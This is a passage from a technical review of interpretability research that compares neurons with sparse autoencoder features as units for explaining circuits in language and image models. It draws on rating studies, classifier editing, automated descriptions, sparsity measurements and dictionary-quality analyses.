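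Knowing the answer in advance also helps, whatever the unit. Earlier work found that Claude adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems in Gemma-2-2B, only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names referring to an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or other tokens in the prompt. The groups still scored well on the usual automatic tests, with 87 percent on a task where guessing gives 10, because those tests reward groups whose members belong together, even if the groups explain nothing.

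Arora and colleagues had more success studying addition with Llama's neurons, but they used labels to find the relevant ones. For each possible last digit of the sum, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums ending in that digit from all others. For every digit, at least one neuron's scores ranked a matching sum above a non-matching one more than 90 percent of the time. They would not have found these neurons from the automatic descriptions. For example, the description of a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents.

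A case study is better evidence about a unit when the researchers have less freedom to choose. Dunefsky and colleagues picked their features at random and guessed their meaning before looking, and ADAG grouped the neurons behind the pill advice without a known circuit to copy. Patel and colleagues fixed the questions and the model before comparing units. Of the three, only Patel and colleagues compared features with neurons, and they measured how easily the units could be labelled, not how much of the behaviour they explain.

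## Which units people and language models can understand

Researchers turned to features because neurons were hard to label. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron, the most obvious unit of computation in a network, "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". But by late 2026 researchers at two AI companies were publishing evidence that people can understand neurons. The two sides have rarely run the same test, so their results conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest.

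### Human ratings

Marks and colleagues had people rate features and "neurons" for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. For each unit, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most under ablation, and a set of passages with the unit's activations shaded. Raters also described each unit in writing. The table gives the average scores.

| Units shown to raters | Features | "Neurons" |
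|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for a classifier of professions | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Features scored higher than "neurons" in every row. The gap was about 20 points for random units and about 45 for the units that mattered most to the classifier. This is because important features were easier to understand than random ones, while important "neurons" were about as hard to understand as any others.

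The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, which influenced the scores, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Marks and colleagues also noticed that raters tended to describe a unit's topic, such as politics, and overlook its grammar, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the scores for the agreement features, because their role is grammatical.

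As in the agreement experiment, these "neurons" were output or residual stream coordinates. One of them was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and around capital letters and numbers. The ratings are good evidence that features are easier to understand than arbitrary directions, but they don't show how hidden MLP neurons would have scored.

### Editing a classifier by reading its parts

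A rating measures whether people feel they understand a unit. Marks and colleagues also tested whether people understood features well enough to act on that understanding, using a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person examines the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those unrelated to the intended task.

They deliberately trained a classifier that relied on the wrong signal. It used Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent.

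The classifier's circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of those responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". The features they kept included one for nursing, which was active on "nurse" and "RN". They set the 55 features they had judged irrelevant to zero, without using any new labels. In the table, the worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations that the classifier got right least often. All figures are percentages, and the ideal figure for gender is 50.

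| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Rival method based on 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the same biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 "neurons" chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
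| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the "neurons", so they gave up on running SHIFT with them. Instead, they used labels from the balanced set to pick the 55 "neurons" with the most influence on gender. Even with this advantage, accuracy for the worst group reached only 41.5 percent.

The result for features is impressive because a person's selection, made without labels, did as well on profession as a selection made with labels. It would be more impressive with a control that removed 55 of the circuit's 67 features at random. The person also removed 55, so the comparison would show how much their interpretation of the features contributed beyond the effect of removing most of the circuit.

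The result for "neurons" is weaker than it looks because these were output coordinates again, and removing 55 of them could leave most of a widely spread concept in place. The selection with labels isn't a true upper limit either, since features chosen that way did worse on the worst group than features chosen by reading. This is presumably because the selection ranked units by their effect on gender, not by accuracy for the worst group. Repeating the experiment with hidden MLP neurons would be a much better test of the two units.

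### A larger test with images

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of unit using a matching task instead of ratings. In each trial, the 481 participants, recruited online, saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image classifier (ResNet50 or VGG16) and nine that did not. They then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. The choice is harder when the unit responds to a mixture of things, because the first nine images then share no obvious pattern.

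Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons in each model, all taken from just before a ReLU, so their activations had a privileged basis. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to decompose the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. They chose it over an SAE because it is more stable and can't produce directions that the ReLU rules out.

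In the first experiment, on ResNet50, participants were right 83.5 percent of the time with dictionary directions and 78.8 percent with neurons. But some of these trials were too easy. If a unit's images all show fish and the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can pick the fish without noticing what activates the unit. The second experiment therefore drew both sets of images from similar categories where possible, and the gap widened, with 85.1 percent correct for dictionary directions and 76.2 percent for neurons. With VGG16, the figures were 81.5 and 77.1 percent. All three differences were statistically significant.

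These effects are moderate. In the second experiment, participants made 37 percent fewer mistakes with dictionary directions than with neurons, but they still got more than three quarters of the neuron trials right. Dictionary directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers of both models, while neurons showed no clear trend.

Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each dictionary direction $d$ is spread over the $p$ neurons in its layer:

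$$\mathcal{H}(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}.$$

The score is 1 for a direction that lies along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them has $\lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2 = 10$ and scores (16 − 10) / 15 = 0.40. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. Colin and colleagues take ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, but rotating the features would also spread them over many neurons.

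ResNet50 looked easier to understand than the other model when participants judged dictionary directions, but the two models looked about equal when participants judged neurons. Ranking models by how readable their neurons are could therefore partly measure how well each model's features line up with its neurons.

The dictionary directions influenced the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons they came from, so participants were looking at patterns the classifiers used. However, the design favours narrow units. Splitting a neuron's top images into ten themes and keeping only the most common theme will give a more uniform set of images even if the neuron has one broad meaning, such as dogs. Colin and colleagues say future work should test dictionaries learned from a full layer's activations, which is how researchers train the SAEs used for circuits.

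### Rereading the famous polysemantic neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the reading of this neuron as polysemantic while at OpenAI. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. Anyone can test this explanation by showing the neuron V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

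In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and they used the circuit to introduce superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

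InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata blames weak tools for inspecting later layers and an architecture that made them "overflow". When the model was retrained with more recent design improvements, but with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model has a neuron for each kind.

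That is a difficulty for the superposition account, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did this, but they had to represent unrelated artificial features, so there was no coarser concept they could represent instead. Real images contain many coarser concepts. It is less clear that language does, since a model that needs to represent both Korean text and HTTP requests can't merge them into a sensible concept.

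Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but someone reading a circuit still needs to know all of them, because the label "iy" wouldn't explain why the neuron fires in a sentence about home repairs.

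Neurons in the gated MLPs of language models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" of each neuron separately. Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Those numbers are far higher than anything reported in 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models probably account for some of the improvement, and so does a change in definitions. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something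 unrelated when negative now counts as two clean poles instead of one polysemantic neuron.

Counting poles is reasonable for circuits, because a neuron has only one sign at each token. The other choices are harder to defend precisely, and Cammarata doesn't try to. The 90 percent figure depends on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one thing. For example, a "Titanic" neuron activates most strongly on text about the ship, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata included the figure because early reviewers of the essay wanted a rough number, and describes it as a rough guide.

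### What a neuron adds to the output

Most judgements of polysemanticity are based on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron outputs. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

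A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs but have a single, obvious effect on the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it promotes the token "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for superposition because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so a vector that mixed unrelated concepts would add all of them every time the neuron was active. The low figure suggests that such mixtures are rare, at least among concepts that the J-lens can detect. It doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one kind of input, since the John neuron, for example,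 responds to more than one.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps with circuit analysis because a label for a neuron's output in one layer remains useful when that output reaches a neuron in a later layer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether these labels are useful in practice, much as SHIFT did for features, in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the J-lens's readings of their outputs. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.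 Marks and colleagues could not run such a test on output coordinates because they could not interpret enough of them to choose which to use.

### Descriptions written by language models

A large model has a million or so neurons, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models describe both neurons and features. Researchers usually score a description by how well another model can use it to predict the unit's activity.

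Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, applied a more elaborate version to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used hidden MLP neurons, and AI agents ran experiments on each one before describing it. They evaluated the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
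- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the predictions took the place of the real values. This recovered 73 percent of the damage that ablating the neuron does, measured against the most that any such substitution could restore.
- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

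A description can pass the detection test and still be a poor guide to ordinary text. Using random passages for comparison makes the test fairly easy. The description "mentions Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron actually responds to the Rocky Mountains or skiing. False alarms can also far outnumber correct detections when a neuron is rarely active. If it is active in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not the neuron is active, then among 100,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

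Simulation is a more demanding test, because a vague description leads to wrong activations, which make the model's predictions worse. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible substitute would lower it by 0.08, a score of 73 percent means that a description a few lines long lowered it by 0.058, recovering a substantial part of what the neuron does.

Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's strong activations by the circuits behind them. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

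### How many neurons a model needs

If most of a neuron's activity were weak but important, descriptions of its strong activations would miss a lot. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

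That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, had to keep under the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. The table shows the results for ordinary models, in which every token uses the whole MLP layer.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
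|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for a single prediction, but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. The falling share suggests that neurons become more specialised as models grow, but accounting for everything behind one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would still mean reading 286,000 neurons.

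Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, so the counts for whole models are no argument against neuron circuits.

According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and descriptions of neurons are also most precise for strong activations. By definition, each neuron is in that range on 6 percent of tokens, so about 6 percent of neurons are in it on an average token. This range could cover most of what matters in the Qwen model, which needed only 7.8 percent of its expert neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent. If the same range applied there, more than two thirds of the activations it needs would fall outside it, where descriptions are less precise.

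inneratom-ai also questioned the figure for the Qwen model itself. The model has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 percent, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8.

They also object that neurons in an expert can look selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens, simply because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The effect may be smaller in the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends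 much less on which token it is, but they have not yet run this check there.

### Objections to the larger claim

Cammarata's essay concludes that the outlook for understanding neural networks is much better than researchers had feared. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. In the same coverage, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

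Potts's criticism is fair to the essay, a self-described working hypothesis, but it predates the measurements that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published in November. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible because they concern different things. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still understand very little about how the network works.

A further objection is that results from testing descriptions on ordinary text may not carry over to the unusual inputs that produce unexpected, sometimes harmful behaviour. The LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate such behaviour. This is a practical worry, because Shone and Dunlap cite earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change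 with the dataset. It applies equally to features, which researchers also label using the text that activates them.

### Features and neurons under one protocol

The evidence shows that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed, but not that they are more readable than features. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which rules out the possibility that any direction would look meaningful to their agents. Their main figures don't include equivalent results for features from a dictionary trained on the same model.

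Few of the direct comparisons used both SAE features and hidden MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with output coordinates rather than hidden neurons, and Colin and colleagues compared neurons with features from a different kind of dictionary. Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with hidden neurons and found the features substantially more interpretable. But as Colin and colleagues note, a single author rated all 162 units, and the model had only one layer. In Patel and colleagues' work on state capitals, which also used hidden neurons, a language model could place a larger share of transcoder features than of neurons into meaningful groups.

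All four comparisons favoured features, though each has a weakness that could have exaggerated their advantage. None used the methods behind the recent results for neurons, such as separating positive from negative activations or labelling a neuron by what it writes. A natural next step would be to train a dictionary on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have the same agents describe its features, and score the descriptions on the same detection and simulation tests.

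### From a readable unit to a readable circuit

Even a perfect score on those tests would not guarantee a readable circuit. Suppose 90 percent of a model's units have accurate labels and an explanation involves a chain of five units. If errors are independent, all five labels are right only 59 percent of the time. A circuit of 200 units would have about 20 inaccurately labeled units, and the explanation could depend on any of them.

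The labels also have to describe what a unit does in the circuit. Someone tracing how Llama names the author of the fourth Gospel would find the John neuron near the end, with an automated description that doesn't mention John. The description might be accurate about what activates the neuron but leave the last step unexplained. Tigges and colleagues' modes are better suited to circuits because they depend on how a neuron interacts with its neighbours, but a reader has to know which mode applies to the prompt.

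Sometimes the connections between features reveal more than their labels do. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages on which Pythia-70M seemed to be doing the same thing, then found a feature circuit for each group. In one group, the model always predicted "to", and the circuit revealed two mechanisms where the passages alone had suggested one. Some features responded to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and others responded to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The two sets affected the output by partly separate routes.

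They found thousands of circuits like this but annotated only a few, and they acknowledge that evaluating them is an open problem. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons Llama uses to recall a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact, so a person can interpret them one by one. But many of these neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets the fact wrong, so no short list of them explains the answer.

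## How dictionary quality changes the comparison

Neurons are part of the model, but sparse autoencoder features come from a dictionary that has to be trained, and the dictionary's faults affect any circuit built from those features. When features do badly in a comparison, the cause may be a poor dictionary rather than a weakness of features in general. Whether a better dictionary would change the result depends on whether better training can remove the faults that make circuits larger or harder to read.

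### What the reconstruction leaves out

The 19 dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M varied a lot in quality. The table shows four of them, with layers numbered from 0. The last column is the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss, in nats, when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Place in the model | Variance missed | Active features per token | Added loss |
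|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 17 percent | 132 | 0.01 |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 1 percent | 88 | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 1 | 15 percent | 54 | 0.45 |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 4 percent | 68 | 0.58 |

The share of variance a dictionary misses is a poor guide to how much it raises the model's loss. The attention dictionary missed far more variance than the MLP dictionary but raised the loss by about a tenth as much. This is partly because the model depends less on that attention layer, but the MLP dictionary did worse even after allowing for that. It prevented 88 percent of the increase in loss that zeroing its layer would cause, compared with 95 percent for the attention dictionary. Evidently, a small part of an activation can carry a lot of what the model needs.

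The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to capture matters for a circuit only if it affects the behaviour under study. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, error terms accounted for a smaller share of a circuit's total effect, and they suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. That would tie the measure directly to circuits, but they mention it only in passing and give no figures.

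If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, a wider dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this is probably not the case. They studied Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the same public collections that Arora and colleagues later used for subject-verb agreement, and split each error into two parts:

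$$\epsilon(x) = Bx + \eta(x).$$

Here $B$ is the matrix, fitted along with a constant, that best predicts the error from the activation $x$, and $\eta(x)$ is the nonlinear remainder. The linear part explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries got wider, as one would expect if it contains the features still to be learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across widths as long as L0 was fixed, and in other layers it fell somewhat. Choosing feature activations with a slower but more accurate algorithm reduced the total error by a few percent but barely changed the nonlinear part. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear part, but made the representation less sparse.

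Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, which matters more for circuits. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions too. If the trend continues, even a very wide dictionary will leave error terms that a faithful circuit may need.

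Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of one residual stream dictionary's error from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. Researchers might therefore be able to trace part of a circuit's error term to labeled features, although about 90 percent would remain unexplained.

### Errors across several layers

A circuit usually passes through many layers, so small losses could add up. Suppose each of 12 layers has a dictionary that preserves 95 percent of an effect, and these fractions multiply across layers. Only $0.95^{12}$, or about 54 percent, of the effect would remain at the end. If each dictionary preserved 99 percent, about 89 percent would remain. Slightly better dictionaries at each layer could therefore let a circuit explain most of a behaviour instead of only about half.

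Real errors don't necessarily multiply this way. If a dictionary covers only an MLP layer's output, information can bypass it through the residual stream. A later layer may compensate for a loss, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small, or it may amplify a small error into a large one. The error at a given layer may also be irrelevant to the task.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that the loss figures in most SAE papers understate how much SAEs degrade a model's predictions. He estimated that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Feature circuits need dictionaries at several layers, which could make this worse. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves,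 and newer dictionaries may do better.

Circuit researchers mostly keep the error terms so that accumulated error doesn't lower the circuit's faithfulness, but this makes the explanation less complete.

### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

A dictionary's contents depend largely on its width (the number of features) and its L0. Raising L0 reduces the error but gives the circuit search more active features to consider. In Pythia-70M, the averages Marks and colleagues report add up to about 1,860 active features per token across all 19 dictionaries. A circuit of fewer than 100 nodes is possible only because most of those features don't matter to verb agreement.

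Widening the dictionary can split one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the training objective encourages this, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept. Earlier work by Till and by Chanin and colleagues had already traced splitting and absorption to the combination of sparsity and hierarchy.

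Suppose a model represents "plural" as a direction $p$ and "family member" as a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length one, and every family word in the data is plural. For "parents", the activation is $p + c$. A dictionary with features for $p$ and $c$ needs both, each with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary with features for $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only the second, with an activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is also about 1.41. Both dictionaries have two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty.

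Training therefore favours the second dictionary. Its "plural" feature is active on "cars" and "managers" but not on "parents", because the family feature has absorbed the plural direction, an effect called feature absorption. If every kind of plural noun gets its own feature, the general feature disappears and the concept has split into the specific ones.

Absorption mainly makes feature labels less reliable. Someone who sees the "plural" feature inactive on "parents" could conclude that the model hasn't represented the plural, even though a feature labelled "family members" carries that information. This problem may have occurred in the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B.

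Splitting mainly affects size, and it can make a circuit look larger or smaller. Suppose a single "plural" feature would have an average effect of 0.6 on the metric, and a wider dictionary splits it into 12 features, each active on a twelfth of the sentences. Each then has an average effect of 0.05. A faithful circuit for the whole dataset needs all 12, although any one sentence uses only one. But Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for their annotated Pythia circuits, which would exclude all 12 and make the circuit smaller only because it had lost the concept.

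Features keep splitting as a dictionary gets wider, with no natural width at which they stop. Dorrell shows that in the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, the best solution assigns a separate concept to every ray of data, meaning every set of activations that differ only in length. No real dictionary is that wide, and the analysis assumes ideal training with the standard sparsity penalty, but it still explains why a wider dictionary can have less error without being better for circuits. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, in which the wider dictionary hardly changed circuit size.

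Dorrell also derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, including that no feature should be active only when another one is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but failed more often as the test data became less similar to it. This could be a problem for circuit research, which often applies a dictionary trained on general text to a few sentence templates. It may partly explain the gap between general-text and task-trained SAEs on indirect object identification.

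### Different features from the same data

Training an SAE twice on the same activations, with different random starting values, can produce two different dictionaries. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that such runs shared only about 30 percent of their features. If the features in a circuit were no more reproducible than the rest, two 100-node circuits for the same behaviour would share only about 30 nodes. Features with a strong effect on the output may be more reproducible than average, but the 30 percent figure doesn't measure that.

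A stable dictionary alone would not solve this. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. A small example makes this plausible. Take a dictionary with the directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(2, 1)$ equals $2a + b$, but it also equals $a + 1.41c$, up to rounding. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but one gives a circuit with $b$ and the other a circuit with $c$.

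The ambiguity arises because $c$ overlaps heavily with the other two directions. Nelson and colleagues show that the choice of features becomes nearly unique if the features active in the data are close to perpendicular and their combinations meet some conditions on how varied they are. They also let activations in the standard top-k SAE be negative, so that it no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. Together with other changes, this made the results more stable and reduced reconstruction error, so at least some of the instability comes from the design of the SAE.

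Dictionary instability affects a circuit's labels more than its size. Two dictionaries could give equally small and faithful circuits but different accounts of how the model works. One circuit might use a "plural noun" feature, while the other uses features for "family members" and "vehicles". Both could be useful descriptions, but researchers should not claim that either one identifies the model's own variables.

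Neurons have an advantage here because everyone who studies a model studies the same neurons. Neuron circuits still vary with the ranking method, as Li and Subramani found, but feature circuits depend on both the ranking method and the dictionary.

### Whether better scores mean better circuits

Reconstruction error and L0 don't measure most of these faults, so researchers developed broader tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of them, found that the usual measures can favour the wrong dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, were much better than other designs at separating concepts but slightly worse at reconstruction. Nesting helps keep broad features in the smaller dictionaries, so it should reduce splitting.

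Chanin found that several of the benchmark's scores are unreliable, so this result may be less promising for circuits than it sounds. One test, spurious correlation removal, automates the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses. It removes the features most associated with an unwanted signal and measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears. Another, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the features for one class harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for other classes.

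Chanin tested spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation on 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary, which had the correct directions and activations. When the test removed the 10 most relevant features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 features removed, the correlation was close to zero.

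On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they train. This casts doubt on the automated scores but not on the original SHIFT result, for which a person chose the features by inspecting them.

Small differences between dictionaries were even harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and computed 34 scores for them. For only seven scores were the differences between versions clearly larger than the random variation between runs. Four were basic measures of reconstruction, two came from a test that uses a few features to classify text, and one measured whether editing a fact leaves related facts alone. That last score may be the most relevant to circuits, because it involves changing the model's activations, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

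Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on automatic interpretation, text classification and causal editing. If that holds widely, a good score on those tests is weak evidence of what training has added. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on indirect object identification, however, SAEs trained on the task clearly outperformed versions with random directions.

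None of the SAEBench scores measures a circuit's size or faithfulness, so the link between better scores and better circuits rests on plausible arguments and a little evidence, such as Marks and colleagues' remark about error terms. A direct test would be to find a circuit for the same behaviour with each of many dictionaries, then check which scores predicted the smaller or more faithful circuits. This should be practical for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, because Chanin has released dictionaries for that layer saved at different stages of training, and researchers have already used the model to study subject-verb agreement.

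### The cost of choosing from a large dictionary

Counting nodes hides one advantage of a large dictionary, which is that it offers more units to choose from. Suppose one researcher picks 100 features out of a million and another picks 100 neurons out of 4,000. The first has made a much more specific choice, and describing it takes more information. The number of bits needed to specify $k$ units out of $N$ is

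$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k}.$$

The table gives the result for this example and for a 200-node circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. For features, it assumes the Llama Scope dictionaries for MLP outputs with 32,768 features in each of 32 layers, the size that Arora and colleagues used.

| Units available | Units in the circuit | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 neurons | 100 | 670 |
| 1,000,000 features | 100 | 1,468 |
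| 458,752 neurons in Llama | 200 | 2,516 |
| 1,048,576 features for Llama | 200 | 2,755 |

In the first pair, the feature circuit takes more than twice as many bits to specify as the neuron circuit. The same number of bits could specify about 280 of the 4,000 neurons, so a feature circuit would have to be almost three times smaller than a neuron circuit to take equally few bits. In Llama the correction is minor, because the model has nearly half as many neurons as the dictionaries have features. Specifying about 180 features takes as many bits as specifying 200 neurons. Choosing units from a larger set therefore does take more bits, but this can't explain much of the result on subject-verb agreement.

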